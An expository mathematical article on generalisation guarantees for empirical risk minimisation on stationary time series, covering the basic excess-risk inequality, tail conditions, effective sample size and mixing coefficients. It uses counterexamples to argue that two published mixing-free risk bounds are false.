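# Generalisation guarantees for empirical risk minimisation on dependent data, including networks with one hidden layer

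## Prediction from a single time series: the problem and the basic tools

Empirical risk minimisation fits a predictor to data by choosing, from a fixed class of candidates, the one with the smallest average loss on the observations. Ordinary least squares is the most familiar example. The standard proof that the chosen predictor will also do well on new data assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. In a time series, the observations are dependent. For example, today's temperature or electricity demand carries over into tomorrow's. The forecaster also normally sees only one path of the series.

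The data are pairs $(X_1,Y_1),\dots,(X_T,Y_T)$. The number $Y_t$ is the target, and $X_t$ is a vector of $d$ inputs known at the time of the forecast, which may include past values of $Y$. Each parameter $\theta$ in a set $\Theta$ gives a predictor $f_\theta$, and the loss is the squared error. The series is stationary, meaning that its joint distributions stay the same when one shifts it in time. The empirical risk of $\theta$ is its average loss on the sample,

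$$R_T(\theta)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(Y_t-f_\theta(X_t)\bigr)^2,$$

and the empirical risk minimiser (ERM), written $\hat\theta$, is any parameter that makes this as small as possible. The risk $R(\theta)=\mathbb E\,(Y-f_\theta(X))^2$ is the expected loss on a new pair $(X,Y)$ from the stationary distribution, independent of the sample. For the ERM the expectation runs over the new pair only, with $\hat\theta$ held fixed, so $R(\hat\theta)$ still varies from sample to sample.

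The excess risk $R(\hat\theta)-\inf_{\theta}R(\theta)$ is the gap between the risk of the ERM and that of the best predictor in the class. Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh (2026), in *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data*, look for a pair $(B_T,\delta_T)$ such that the excess risk is at most $B_T$ with probability at least $1-\delta_T$. When $B_T$ and $\delta_T$ both go to zero as $T$ grows, this bound is an oracle inequality, meaning that in the limit the ERM predicts as well as if the best $\theta$ had been known from the start.

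That is a guarantee relative to the class, and the class may be poor. With squared loss the best predictor of all is the regression function $f^*(x)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x]$, and van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, writes the risk of any predictor $f$ as

$$R(f)=\mathbb E\,\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)+\mathbb E\,\bigl(f^*(X)-f(X)\bigr)^2 .$$

No predictor based on $X$ can remove the variance term. If the class does not contain $f^*$, part of the remaining term stays however long the series gets. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, call that part the approximation error and distinguish it from the estimation error, which arises because the sample is finite. An oracle inequality bounds only the estimation error.

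### Which new observation?

For independent data "a new observation" is unambiguous. For a time series it can mean at least three things, and a small example shows how far apart they can be. Take the first-order autoregression

$$U_t=0.9\,U_{t-1}+W_t,$$

where the $W_t$ are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. As Borges, Cintra and colleagues (2020), in *Low-complexity Architecture for AR(1) Inference*, recall, a stationary process of this type has correlation $0.9^{l}$ between values $l$ steps apart. Its variance is $1/(1-0.81)\approx 5.26$. The task is to forecast $Y_t=U_t$ from $X_t=U_{t-1}$.

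Suppose the forecaster uses a bad class, the constants $f_c(x)=c$. On an independent draw from the stationary distribution, the risk is $5.26+c^2$, so the best constant is 0. But if the observed path ends at $U_T=3$, the next value has mean 2.7 and variance 1 given that past, and the expected loss of $c$ is $1+(2.7-c)^2$. The constant 0, which is best on average, then has expected loss 8.29 on the next value, while the constant 2.7 has expected loss 1.

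The risk on an independent draw measures how well a rule does at a typical moment of the process, unconnected with the training period. It suits a rule that someone will apply much later, or to another series with the same behaviour. The expected loss on the continuation of the observed path, given its past, measures how well the rule predicts what happens next, which is usually what a forecaster wants to know. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, take this path-dependent error as their objective and call it a finer measure than the error averaged over all possible histories. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) makes the same distinction. *Conditional Risk Minimization for Stochastic Processes* (2015) adds the practical difficulty seen in the example, that the best predictor depends on the history and so changes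 at every step.

Risk can also be defined as the expected loss averaged over an independent copy of the whole series, as Brownlees and Guðmundsson (2022) do in *Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization for Linear Regression with Dependent Data*. This measures how the fitted rule would perform if the whole history were rerun. For a stationary series and a predictor with a fixed set of inputs, all $T$ terms of the average have the same expectation, so this risk equals the risk on an independent draw. The two differ if the distribution drifts over time or if the predictor uses an ever longer past, as hidden Markov and moving-average models do. Because of the growing past, *Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* (2011) distinguishes the risk over a finite history from its limit as the history grows.

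Amorino and colleagues use the independent draw because it keeps the analysis close to the literature on independent data, and they remark that the alternatives lead to essentially the same analysis with more notation. That seems right for long horizons, but it seems to understate the difference for short ones. Brownlees and Guðmundsson also bound the average loss over the next $H$ observations given the past, for linear regression with $p$ parameters. Their bound contains a term of order $p\log T/T$, as before, plus another of order $p\log T/H$. With $H=1$ the extra term makes the bound useless, however large $T$ is. The extra term has to shrink with $H$ and not with $T$ because the last observation still affects the values that follow it. In the autoregression, starting from $U_T=3$, the expected value twenty steps ahead is still 0.36, and 0 becomes the best constant prediction again only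 over a long stretch.

A better class can remove the conflict. With $f_\theta(x)=\theta x$, the risk on an independent draw is $1+5.26\,(0.9-\theta)^2$, and the risk for the next step after $U_T=3$ is $1+9\,(0.9-\theta)^2$. Choosing $\theta=0.9$ minimises both, and it also minimises the next-step risk after any other past.

### The basic inequality

The analysis of the ERM starts from an inequality that involves no probability. Let $\theta_0$ be a parameter with the smallest risk in the class (if none exists, one that comes arbitrarily close). Adding and subtracting the empirical risks gives

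$$R(\hat\theta)-R(\theta_0)=\bigl[R(\hat\theta)-R_T(\hat\theta)\bigr]+\bigl[R_T(\hat\theta)-R_T(\theta_0)\bigr]+\bigl[R_T(\theta_0)-R(\theta_0)\bigr].$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat\theta$ minimises $R_T$. Each of the outer brackets is a gap between risk and empirical risk for some member of the class, and so is no larger than the largest such gap. Hence

$$R(\hat\theta)-\inf_{\theta\in\Theta}R(\theta)\;\le\;2\sup_{\theta\in\Theta}\bigl|R_T(\theta)-R(\theta)\bigr| .$$

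These lines do not use independence, so the inequality also holds for a time series. The only difficult step is bounding the supremum. Van der Laan bounds the two outer brackets together rather than separately. This gives a sharper inequality because the losses of two similar predictors fluctuate together, so their difference fluctuates little. The sharper inequality is the starting point for rates faster than $1/\sqrt T$.

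We take a supremum because we need a bound that holds for every predictor in the class at once. The bracket with $\theta_0$ does not require this, because $\theta_0$ does not depend on the sample and the law of large numbers applies to its average loss. In the bracket with $\hat\theta$, however, Bartlett and colleagues point out that $R_T(\hat\theta)$ is a biased estimate of $R(\hat\theta)$, because the same data were used to choose $\hat\theta$. Suppose 1,000 predictors guess the outcomes of 100 fair coin tosses at random. Each has a true error rate of one half, but the best of them will get only about 34 tosses wrong, and ERM selects that one. A bound that holds with 95% probability for any one predictor fixed in advance does not rule this out, because it can be expected to fail for about 50 of the 1,000.

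### The benchmark for independent data

For independent observations and a finite class, two short steps give such a bound. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, sets them out for losses between 0 and some constant $B$. Fix one $\theta$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds an exponential moment of its error: for every $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda T\,[R(\theta)-R_T(\theta)]}\le e^{T\lambda^2B^2/8}.$$

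This is the only step that uses independence, which turns the expectation of a product of $T$ exponentials into a product of $T$ expectations. By Markov's inequality, the probability that $R(\theta)-R_T(\theta)$ exceeds $s$ is at most $\exp(T\lambda^2B^2/8-T\lambda s)$. Choosing $\lambda=4s/B^2$ minimises this bound and gives $\exp(-2Ts^2/B^2)$. The same bound holds for deviations in the other direction.

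If the class has $N$ members, the probability that at least one of them deviates by more than $s$ is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, $2N\exp(-2Ts^2/B^2)$. This is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to $\delta$ and solving for $s$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sup_{\theta\in\Theta}|R_T(\theta)-R(\theta)|\le B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/\delta)}{2T}} .$$

Take $T=10{,}000$, $B=1$ and $\delta=0.05$. For a single predictor, the gap is at most 0.014. For a thousand predictors, it is at most 0.023, and the basic inequality doubles this to a bound of 0.046 on the excess risk. For a million predictors, the bound on the excess risk is still only 0.059. Alquier attributes the logarithm of the class size to having to learn which predictor is best. Because the logarithm grows slowly, the bound stays informative as long as $N$ is small compared with $e^{T}$.

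Classes with continuous parameters are infinite, and there the sum over members diverges. The remedy is to replace the class by a finite grid of representatives. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ of $\Theta$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ that together contain $\Theta$. Suppose that moving the parameter by a distance $\varepsilon$ changes the loss on any observation by at most $L\varepsilon$. Every $\theta$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the centre of some ball, and replacing $\theta$ by that centre changes both the risk and the empirical risk by at most $L\varepsilon$. Therefore

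$$\sup_{\theta\in\Theta}|R_T(\theta)-R(\theta)|\le \max_{\text{centres }\theta_j}|R_T(\theta_j)-R(\theta_j)|+2L\varepsilon ,$$

and the finite-class bound applies to the centres with $N=N(\varepsilon)$.

For $p$ parameters in a ball of radius $A$, a comparison of volumes gives $N(\varepsilon)\le(3A/\varepsilon)^p$ whenever $\varepsilon\le A$. With $\varepsilon=A/T$ the supremum is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{p\log(3T)+\log(2/\delta)}{2T}}+\frac{2LA}{T}.$$

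For fixed $p$ this is of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$, even if $\delta$ shrinks like $1/T$. With ten parameters and the numbers used above, the bound on the excess risk is about 0.15, plus the small remainder from the grid. Amorino and colleagues call $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ the classical rate of empirical risk minimisation, and results for dependent data should be judged against it. The logarithm comes partly from working at a single resolution. Chaining, which compares predictors through a sequence of ever finer grids, gives a tighter bound. The square root is harder to remove. The argument bounds the ERM's error by the worst error in the class, and Bartlett and colleagues note that in many problems, including classification, avoiding this step would improve the bound by at most a constant factor without stronger assumptions.

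The grid argument also works for discontinuous losses. Brownlees and Guðmundsson need a uniform bound for indicator functions that equal 1 when a linear combination of the inputs exceeds a threshold in absolute value and 0 otherwise, so a small change in the parameter can change the value by 1. They allow half of the permitted error for the centres and half for the variation within each ball, and they bound the expectation of that variation by a constant times $\sqrt p$ times the radius. Because their data are dependent, they replace Hoeffding's inequality at the centres with an inequality for mixing series, in which the dependence between observations fades as the time between them grows.

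### Losses without an upper limit

Hoeffding's inequality needs the constant $B$, and squared error has none when $Y$ can be arbitrarily large. A condition on the tails takes its place. A random variable is sub-Gaussian if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls at least as fast as $\exp(-x^2)$, up to scale. It is sub-exponential if the probability falls at least as fast as $\exp(-x)$, and sub-Weibull of order $\alpha$ if it falls at least as fast as $\exp(-x^{\alpha})$. Amorino and colleagues measure the scale of $V$ by the smallest $c$ for which $\mathbb E\exp\bigl((|V|/c)^{\alpha}\bigr)\le 2$, and Markov's inequality then gives

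$$\mathbb P(|V|>x)\le 2\exp\bigl(-(x/c)^{\alpha}\bigr).$$

Smaller $\alpha$ means heavier tails. At five times the scale, the exponential factor is about $10^{-11}$ for $\alpha=2$, 0.007 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.11 for $\alpha=1/2$.

Squaring a variable halves its $\alpha$, so if the target and the predictions are sub-Gaussian, as in the autoregression, the squared loss is sub-exponential. For the average of $T$ independent sub-exponential losses with scale $c$, Amorino and colleagues' inequality gives a deviation of at most a constant times $c\,(\sqrt{x/T}+x/T)$, except with probability $e\cdot e^{-x}$. When $x$ is of order $\log T$, the term $x/T$ is much smaller than the square root, so the classical rate still holds for these unbounded losses. Brownlees and Guðmundsson make a weaker assumption, that the target, the inputs and the products of inputs with forecast errors have slightly more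 than two finite moments. This allows polynomial tails, which are too heavy for any of the exponential conditions.

### What dependence does to an average

Both steps of the benchmark rest on how fast an average settles down, and dependence slows this. For a stationary series with variance $v$ and correlation $\rho_l$ between values $l$ steps apart, expanding the square gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\Bigl(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}U_t\Bigr)=\frac vT\Bigl(1+2\sum_{l=1}^{T-1}\bigl(1-\tfrac lT\bigr)\rho_l\Bigr).$$

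Independent data would give $v/T$. For a first-order autoregression with coefficient $\rho$, the factor in brackets approaches $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, which is 19 when $\rho=0.9$. The mean of 10,000 observations is then about as variable as the mean of $10{,}000/19\approx 526$ independent ones. The exact formula in *T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (2018) gives a factor of 18.98. The Stan reference page *effective sample size* defines this quantity as $T/(1+2\sum_{l\ge1}\rho_l)$ and notes that it can exceed $T$ when successive values are negatively correlated. For 10,000 observations with $\rho=-0.9$, it would be 190,000.

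The effective sample size of 526 is for the average of $U_t$, and other averages over the same path have different effective sample sizes. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) considers products of two independent autoregressions, both with coefficient 0.9. Products $l$ steps apart have correlation $0.81^{l}$, so the variance factor is 9.53. Forty years of monthly climate data, or 480 observations, then count as about 50 independent ones.

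In the forecasting problem with $f_\theta(x)=\theta x$, the squared loss at $\theta=0$ is $U_t^2$. For Gaussian data, its correlation at lag $l$ is also $0.81^{l}$, so 10,000 observations count as about 1,050 independent ones. At $\theta=0.9$ the losses are $W_t^2$, which are independent, so all 10,000 observations count in full.

The variance calculation does not justify replacing 10,000 with 526 in the benchmark, which would raise the bound for a thousand predictors from 0.046 to 0.20. The calculation applies to one function at a time, but the supremum is over a whole class whose members have different correlations. The variance also controls the typical size of an error, while the union bound requires the probability of a large error to be exponentially small. Hoeffding's inequality establishes this by factorising an expectation that no longer factorises when the data are dependent.

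## Measuring dependence, and why some limit on it is needed

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once, records $Y_1=+1$ for heads or $Y_1=-1$ for tails, and sets $Y_t=Y_1$ for every later $t$. The resulting series is stationary, because shifting it in time does not change it, but 10,000 observations carry no more information than one.

Let the class consist of two constant classifiers, one predicting $+1$ and the other $-1$, and let the loss be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. Both classifiers have risk 1/2, because a new independent draw is a new toss. One has empirical risk 0 and the other 1. The largest gap between risk and empirical risk is therefore 1/2, with certainty and for every $T$, so no uniform bound that shrinks with $T$ can hold for this series.

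### Two claims that dependence costs nothing

*Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences*, a preprint by Fabien Lauer, nevertheless states such a bound. It concerns classes with finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Write $\Pi(m)$ for the largest number of different labellings that the class produces on $m$ points. The bound is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $f$ in the class satisfies

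$$R(f)\le R_T(f)+2\sqrt{\frac{2\,\bigl(\log \Pi(2T)+\log(2/\delta)\bigr)}{T}} .$$

This is the classical bound for independent data, but Lauer places no restriction on the dependence. For the two constant classifiers, $\Pi(2T)=2$. With $T=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the classifier that matches the repeated label should have risk at most 0.059, but its risk is 1/2. A second theorem in the preprint, for stationary series, has a faster rate and would bound this risk by 0.002, so both theorems are false as stated.

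The proof begins correctly. Lauer introduces a "ghost" sample of $T$ new observations. Each has the same distribution as the corresponding original observation but is independent of the data and of the other ghost observations. A first lemma replaces the risk by the average loss on the ghost sample. This lemma holds even when the data are dependent, because it only needs the ghost observations to be independent.

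Let $D_t$ be the loss on the $t$-th ghost minus the loss on the $t$-th original. The next step of the proof multiplies each $D_t$ by an independent random sign and wrongly assumes that this preserves the joint distribution of $D_1,\dots,D_T$. It does preserve the distribution of each single $D_t$, which in the coin example takes the values $-1$, 0 and 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. But if a classifier matches the repeated label, all its $D_t$ are 0 or 1 and their average is close to 1/2, whereas after the random sign flips the average is close to 0. Flipping the sign of $D_t$ amounts to swapping the $t$-th observation with its ghost. This swap preserves the joint distribution when the data are independent, but not when the observations are all equal, because the swapped one can then differ from the rest.

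Lauer's bounds based on Rademacher complexity rest instead on a version of McDiarmid's inequality for dependent variables, which the same example refutes. For the average of a single fair 0–1 toss copied $T$ times, the inequality would give a probability of at most $\exp(-0.32\,T)$ of exceeding the mean by more than 0.4, but the true probability is 1/2. The proof replaces observation $t$ by a fixed value and then treats a conditional expectation as free of that observation, although the later observations still depend on it. A valid argument has to include some measure of the dependence. For Markov chains, *Generalization Error Bounds on Deep Learning with Markov Datasets* (2022) develops symmetrisation inequalities that contain the chain's absolute spectral gap, which measures how fast the chain approaches its stationary distribution and is zero for the repeated toss.

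The 2017 version of *Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences*, by Daniel McDonald and Cosma Shalizi, makes a more careful claim, which assumes that the series is stationary and ergodic. A series is ergodic if every event that is unaffected by shifts in time has probability 0 or 1, and the averages of an ergodic series over time converge to their expectations. The repeated coin is not ergodic, because the event "all labels are $+1$" has probability 1/2. McDonald and Shalizi argue that assuming ergodicity loses no generality for someone who observes a single path, since any stationary series is a mixture of ergodic ones and each path comes from one of them. For the repeated coin, the two components are the constant series of $+1$s and the constant series of $-1$s. Within either component, the classifier with empirical risk 0 also has risk 0, so the repeated coin does not contradict their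 bounds.

A small change to the example does not. Let the label switch sign at each step with probability $q=10^{-6}$, independently of everything before. This chain is stationary and ergodic, and 10,000 successive labels all agree with probability 0.99. When they do, one constant classifier again has empirical risk 0 and risk 1/2, so the expected value of the largest gap is at least 0.495. The paper's main theorem bounds this expectation by the Rademacher complexity

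$$\mathbb E\,\sup_{f}\ \frac2T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t\,\ell_t(f),$$

where $\ell_t(f)$ is the loss of $f$ at time $t$ and the $\xi_t$ are independent random signs. For the two constant classifiers and $T=10{,}000$, the complexity is about 0.008.

The proof replaces the usual ghost sample with a "tangent" sequence. For each $t$, it draws a second value $\tilde Y_t$ from the conditional distribution of $Y_t$ given the actual observations up to $t-1$. McDonald and Shalizi write the risk as an expected loss on the tangent values, which is correct when the expectation averages over all possible pasts. They then use Jensen's inequality to move this expectation outside the supremum, as if the tangent values were independent of the data. But with the data held fixed, the expected loss on $\tilde Y_t$ is conditional on the observed past, so it is not the risk. In the switching chain, $\tilde Y_t$ equals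 $Y_{t-1}$ except with probability $10^{-6}$, so the classifier that matches the path has almost no loss on the tangent sequence, while its risk is 1/2. That classifier does forecast the next label well, so the construction suits the path-dependent error better than the risk on an independent draw.

There is also a problem with their bound for losses between 0 and $B$, which adds $12B\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)/T}$ to the complexity. The derivation needs a tail condition on $T$ times the largest gap, with a constant that does not grow with $T$, but boundedness gives that condition only for the gap itself, without the factor $T$. In the switching chain with $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.30, but the actual gap is 0.5 with probability 0.99. The underlying theorem requires $T$ to be "large enough", but $q$ can be made smaller for any given $T$, so no threshold chosen independently of the process would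 make the bound valid.

Neither paper seems to have drawn a published correction. The copy of Lauer's preprint in the French archive HAL carries none, and Shalizi's notebook page *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* (2009, updated February 2026) lists the mixing-free paper under an earlier title without comment. He also writes there that he suspects strong mixing is often unnecessary, and calls this "a pure hunch". Lauer has since returned to mixing conditions in *Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models* (Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues, 2026), which includes a mixing coefficient in every bound for dependent data and does not cite the 2023 preprint.

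### What ergodicity alone gives

Terrence Adams and Andrew Nobel proved in 2010 that if a countable class of sets has finite VC dimension, then for every stationary ergodic series the largest gap between observed frequencies and probabilities tends to zero with probability one. However, *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* notes that the convergence may be arbitrarily slow. Shalizi describes their technique as constructing, whenever uniform convergence fails, arbitrarily large sets of points that the class can label in every way, which contradicts finite VC dimension. Adams and Nobel extended the result to real-valued functions, using a related notion of dimension.

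The switching chain shows why such a theorem cannot give a rate. For any sample size $T$, we can choose $q$ small enough that the label stays constant over the whole sample with probability 0.99. Hence no function of $T$, $\delta$ and the VC dimension that goes to zero as $T$ grows can bound the gap for all ergodic series. A bound that is usable at a given sample size must include a measure of how quickly dependence fades.

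### Three mixing coefficients

Mixing coefficients supply that number. Let $A$ be any event determined by the observations up to time $t$, and let $B$ be any event determined by the observations from time $t+l$ onwards. The three most common coefficients are

$$\alpha(l)=\sup_{A,B}\bigl|\mathbb P(A\cap B)-\mathbb P(A)\mathbb P(B)\bigr|,$$

$$\beta(l)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{B}\bigl|\mathbb P(B\mid \text{past})-\mathbb P(B)\bigr|,$$

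$$\phi(l)=\sup_{A,B:\ \mathbb P(A)>0}\bigl|\mathbb P(B\mid A)-\mathbb P(B)\bigr| .$$

A series is $\alpha$-, $\beta$- or $\phi$-mixing if the corresponding coefficient goes to zero as $l$ grows. In *Strongly Consistent Estimation of the Extended $\ell_1$-Sum of $\phi$-Mixing Coefficients*, Yao (2026) attributes $\alpha$ to Rosenblatt and $\phi$ to Ibragimov.

The coefficients satisfy $2\alpha(l)\le\beta(l)\le\phi(l)$, so $\phi$-mixing implies $\beta$-mixing, which implies $\alpha$-mixing. The second inequality holds because $\beta$ averages over possible pasts, whereas $\phi$ takes the worst past event, however rare. For the first, let $A$ be a past event and $B$ a future event. The deviation $\mathbb P(B\mid\text{past})-\mathbb P(B)$ has mean zero, so its positive and negative parts have equal expectations. Its integral over $A$, which equals $\mathbb P(A\cap B)-\mathbb P(A)\mathbb P(B)$,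 is therefore at most half its mean absolute value in size, and hence at most $\beta(l)/2$. Although $\alpha$-mixing is the weakest of the three conditions, it is traditionally called "strong mixing".

Learning theory mostly uses $\beta$, the total variation distance between the joint distribution of past and future and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Replacing the future by an independent copy therefore changes the probability of any event, however complicated, by at most $\beta(l)$. The coefficient $\alpha$ gives no such guarantee, because it compares only one past event with one future event at a time. Metakalard and colleagues give the formula for $\alpha$ as the formula for $\beta$, but their proofs require the true $\beta$.

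Requiring $\phi(l)$ to tend to zero is too strict for the Gaussian autoregression $U_t=0.9\,U_{t-1}+W_t$. If $U_t$ exceeds a very large value $a$, then $U_{t+l}$ almost certainly exceeds $0.9^{l}a/2$, an event whose unconditional probability is close to zero. Letting $a$ grow gives $\phi(l)=1$ at every lag. Such large values of $U_t$ are so rare that they contribute almost nothing to $\beta$. For large $l$, expanding the Gaussian densities gives $\beta(l)\approx 0.9^{l}/\pi$, or about 0.0016 at lag 50. If the observations are the pairs $(U_{t-1},U_t)$, consecutive pairs share one value, so their coefficient at lag $l$ is that of the series at lag $l-1$.

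The rate at which $\beta(l)$ decays matters as much as its limit. Decay is geometric if $\beta(l)\le Ce^{-cl}$ and polynomial if $\beta(l)\le Cl^{-r}$, for some positive constants $C$, $c$ and $r$. For $\beta(l)$ to fall below $10^{-6}$, observations must be 121 steps apart in the autoregression, more than 1,000 steps apart if $\beta(l)=l^{-2}$, and more than a million steps apart if $\beta(l)=l^{-1}$.

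### Which series are mixing

Stationary Markov chains are the simplest case, because the past affects the future only through the present state. The coefficient $\beta(l)$ is then the total variation distance between the chain's distribution after $l$ steps and its stationary distribution, averaged over starting states. It goes to zero if the chain is irreducible (it can reach every set of positive stationary probability from any start) and aperiodic (it does not cycle through a fixed sequence of sets). It decays geometrically if the chain is geometrically ergodic, which means that the distance to the stationary distribution after $l$ steps is at most $C\rho^l$, where $\rho < 1$ is fixed and $C$ may depend on the starting state.

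For the label that switches with probability $q<1/2$, this gives $\beta(l)=\tfrac12(1-2q)^{l}$. The coefficient decays geometrically, so the series for which the mixing-free bound failed is geometrically mixing. But with $q=10^{-6}$, it takes about 350,000 steps to halve. We can therefore conclude little about a sample of 10,000 from geometric mixing unless we also know the constants.

With $q=1$, the label alternates at every step. This chain is ergodic but periodic, and $\beta(l)$ stays at 1/2. Yet any even number of consecutive observations contains equally many $+1$s and $-1$s, so the empirical risk of each constant classifier equals its risk. So mixing, although sufficient for uniform bounds, is not necessary.

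Autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) models express each value as a linear combination of past values and of present and past noise. They are geometrically $\beta$-mixing if they are stationary, stable, and driven by independent noise with a probability density. In GARCH models, the variance of today's shock depends on earlier squared shocks and variances. These models are also geometrically $\beta$-mixing if they are strictly stationary and the underlying noise has finite variance and a density that is positive around zero. Because GARCH series usually have polynomial tails, they can satisfy the mixing condition and still violate the exponential tail conditions that many bounds also require. Nonlinear autoregressions $Y_t=g(Y_{t-1},\dots,Y_{t-d})+W_t$ are geometrically $\beta$-mixing if $g$ is sufficiently contractive and the noise $W_t$ has a suitable density.

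### An autoregression that is not mixing

Metakalard and colleagues leave out the density. They state that every stable linear system with independent, identically distributed noise is geometrically $\beta$-mixing. A standard counterexample is

$$V_t=\tfrac12\,(V_{t-1}+C_t),$$

where the $C_t$ are independent fair coins with values 0 and 1. The stationary distribution is uniform on $[0,1]$. Written in binary, $V_t=0.C_tC_{t-1}C_{t-2}\dots$, so each step inserts a new first digit and moves all the old digits one place to the right.

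The first digit of $V_t$ is the $(l+1)$-th digit of $V_{t+l}$, so no digit is ever lost. Let $A$ be the event that the first digit of $V_t$ is 0, and let $B$ be the event that the $(l+1)$-th digit of $V_{t+l}$ is 0. These are the same event, with probability 1/2, so $\alpha(l)\ge 1/2-1/4=1/4$. Since $\alpha$ can never exceed 1/4, the series has the largest possible $\alpha$ at every lag. Its $\beta(l)$ is 1 at every lag, because given $V_t$ the value $V_{t+l}$ lies in a set of $2^{l}$ points, which has probability zero under the uniform distribution. This is larger than the $\beta(l)$ of a series that repeats the result of a single coin toss for ever.

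That conclusion makes no sense for forecasting. The correlation at lag $l$ is $2^{-l}$, and 10,000 observations estimate the mean about as precisely as 3,333 independent ones would. The dependence that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure at lag 30 is in the 31st binary digit, which affects the value by less than one part in a billion, so a predictor that varies smoothly with its input cannot exploit it.

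Coefficients that test only smooth functions avoid the problem. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its value changes by no more than its argument does. For a single future value, the $\tau$-mixing coefficient is

$$\tau(l)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{g\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\bigl|\mathbb E[g(V_{t+l})\mid\text{past}]-\mathbb E\,g(V_{t+l})\bigr| ,$$

and the full definition applies the same comparison to several future values at once, with distances averaged over them. The definition resembles that of $\beta$, with smooth functions in place of arbitrary events. To compute it for the coin autoregression, restart the series from an independent uniform value $V_t^*$ and feed it the same later coins. The restarted series is independent of the past and has the right distribution, and after $l$ steps it differs from the original by $2^{-l}|V_t-V_t^*|$. Since two independent uniform values are 1/3 apart on average,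 $\tau(l)\le 2^{-l}/3$, and a direct calculation shows equality.

The table compares the series so far. The last column gives the number of independent observations that 10,000 are worth for estimating the mean.

| Series | $\alpha(l)$ | $\beta(l)$ | $\phi(l)$ | $\tau(l)$ | Worth of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One toss, repeated | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Label switching with probability $10^{-6}$, $\lambda=1-2\cdot10^{-6}$ | $\lambda^l/4$ | $\lambda^l/2$ | $\lambda^l/2$ | $\lambda^l$ | about 1 |
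| Label switching at every step | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | no error at all |
| Gaussian autoregression, coefficient 0.9 (large $l$) | $0.16\cdot0.9^l$ | $0.32\cdot0.9^l$ | 1 | $1.8\cdot0.9^l$ | 526 |
| Coin autoregression | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | $2^{-l}/3$ | 3,333 |

Psi-weak dependence generalises the same idea through covariances. Take a function $f$ of $u$ past observations and a function $g$ of $v$ observations at least $l$ steps later, both bounded and Lipschitz. The condition is

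$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f,g)|\le \psi(f,g)\,\epsilon(l),\qquad \epsilon(l)\to0,$$

where $\psi(f,g)$ depends only on $u$, $v$, the bounds and the Lipschitz constants. Different choices of $\psi$ give different named conditions. For the coin autoregression with $|f|\le1$, the restarted series shows that the covariance is at most $v\,\mathrm{Lip}(g)\,2^{-l}/3$.

*Statistical learning for $\psi$-weakly dependent processes* (2022) builds a theory of learning on this condition. *Rademacher learning rates for iterated random functions* (2025) studies chains that apply a random function to the previous state, and directly assumes contraction, meaning that the function brings different states closer together. The chain does not need to be irreducible or aperiodic. The coin autoregression is an example, because each step halves the distance between two states.

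The class and the loss must then be smooth as well. A classifier that jumps at a threshold is not Lipschitz, and one that returned the 31st digit of its input would fully reveal the old dependence again. With $\beta$, replacing dependent observations by independent ones does not require smoothness, since $\beta$ covers every event.

### Estimating the coefficients from one path

Bounds based on mixing contain $\beta(l)$, which the forecaster does not know. McDonald, Shalizi and Mark Schervish proposed an estimator in 2011 and studied it further in 2015. For a first-order Markov series, it works as follows. Divide the range of the series into bins. Let $\hat\pi_{ij}$ be the fraction of times at which the series is in bin $i$ and then, $l$ steps later, in bin $j$, and let $\hat\pi_i$ be the fraction of time it spends in bin $i$. The estimate is

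$$\hat\beta(l)=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\bigl|\hat\pi_{ij}-\hat\pi_i\hat\pi_j\bigr| .$$

If the series is not Markov, one has to compare blocks of $d$ past and $d$ future values and let $d$ grow slowly with $T$ as the bins narrow. The histogram then has $2d$ dimensions. With ten bins per value and $d=3$, it has a million cells, so $d$ must stay small for any realistic sample.

The method needs the series to be mixing and to have reasonably smooth densities. The coin autoregression shows how it can fail otherwise. With $2^m$ equal bins, the bin of $V_t$ depends only on its first $m$ digits. From lag $m$ onwards, the first $m$ digits of the later value all come from new coin tosses, so the binned values are independent. Even with unlimited data, a histogram with $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ bins would therefore give $\beta(10)=0$, although the true value is 1.

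Sampling noise also limits how small a coefficient a histogram can detect. With ten equally likely bins and 200,000 independent observations, the formula gives about 0.008 on average, although the true coefficient is zero. Metakalard and colleagues apply the method of McDonald and co-workers to a path of 200,000 observations from a Gaussian autoregression with coefficient 0.5. For their bound to hold with 95% probability at a spacing of 17 steps, $\beta(17)$ must be below $4.3\cdot10^{-6}$. The approximation $0.5^{l}/\pi$ gives $2.4\cdot10^{-6}$, so the series itself plausibly meets the requirement, but the noise in such a histogram is more than a thousand times larger. Showing that the coefficient is this small requires a model of the series, or an extrapolation from short lags that assumes geometric decay. *Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* also notes that, as of 2017, nobody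 had derived risk bounds that use estimated coefficients in place of known ones.

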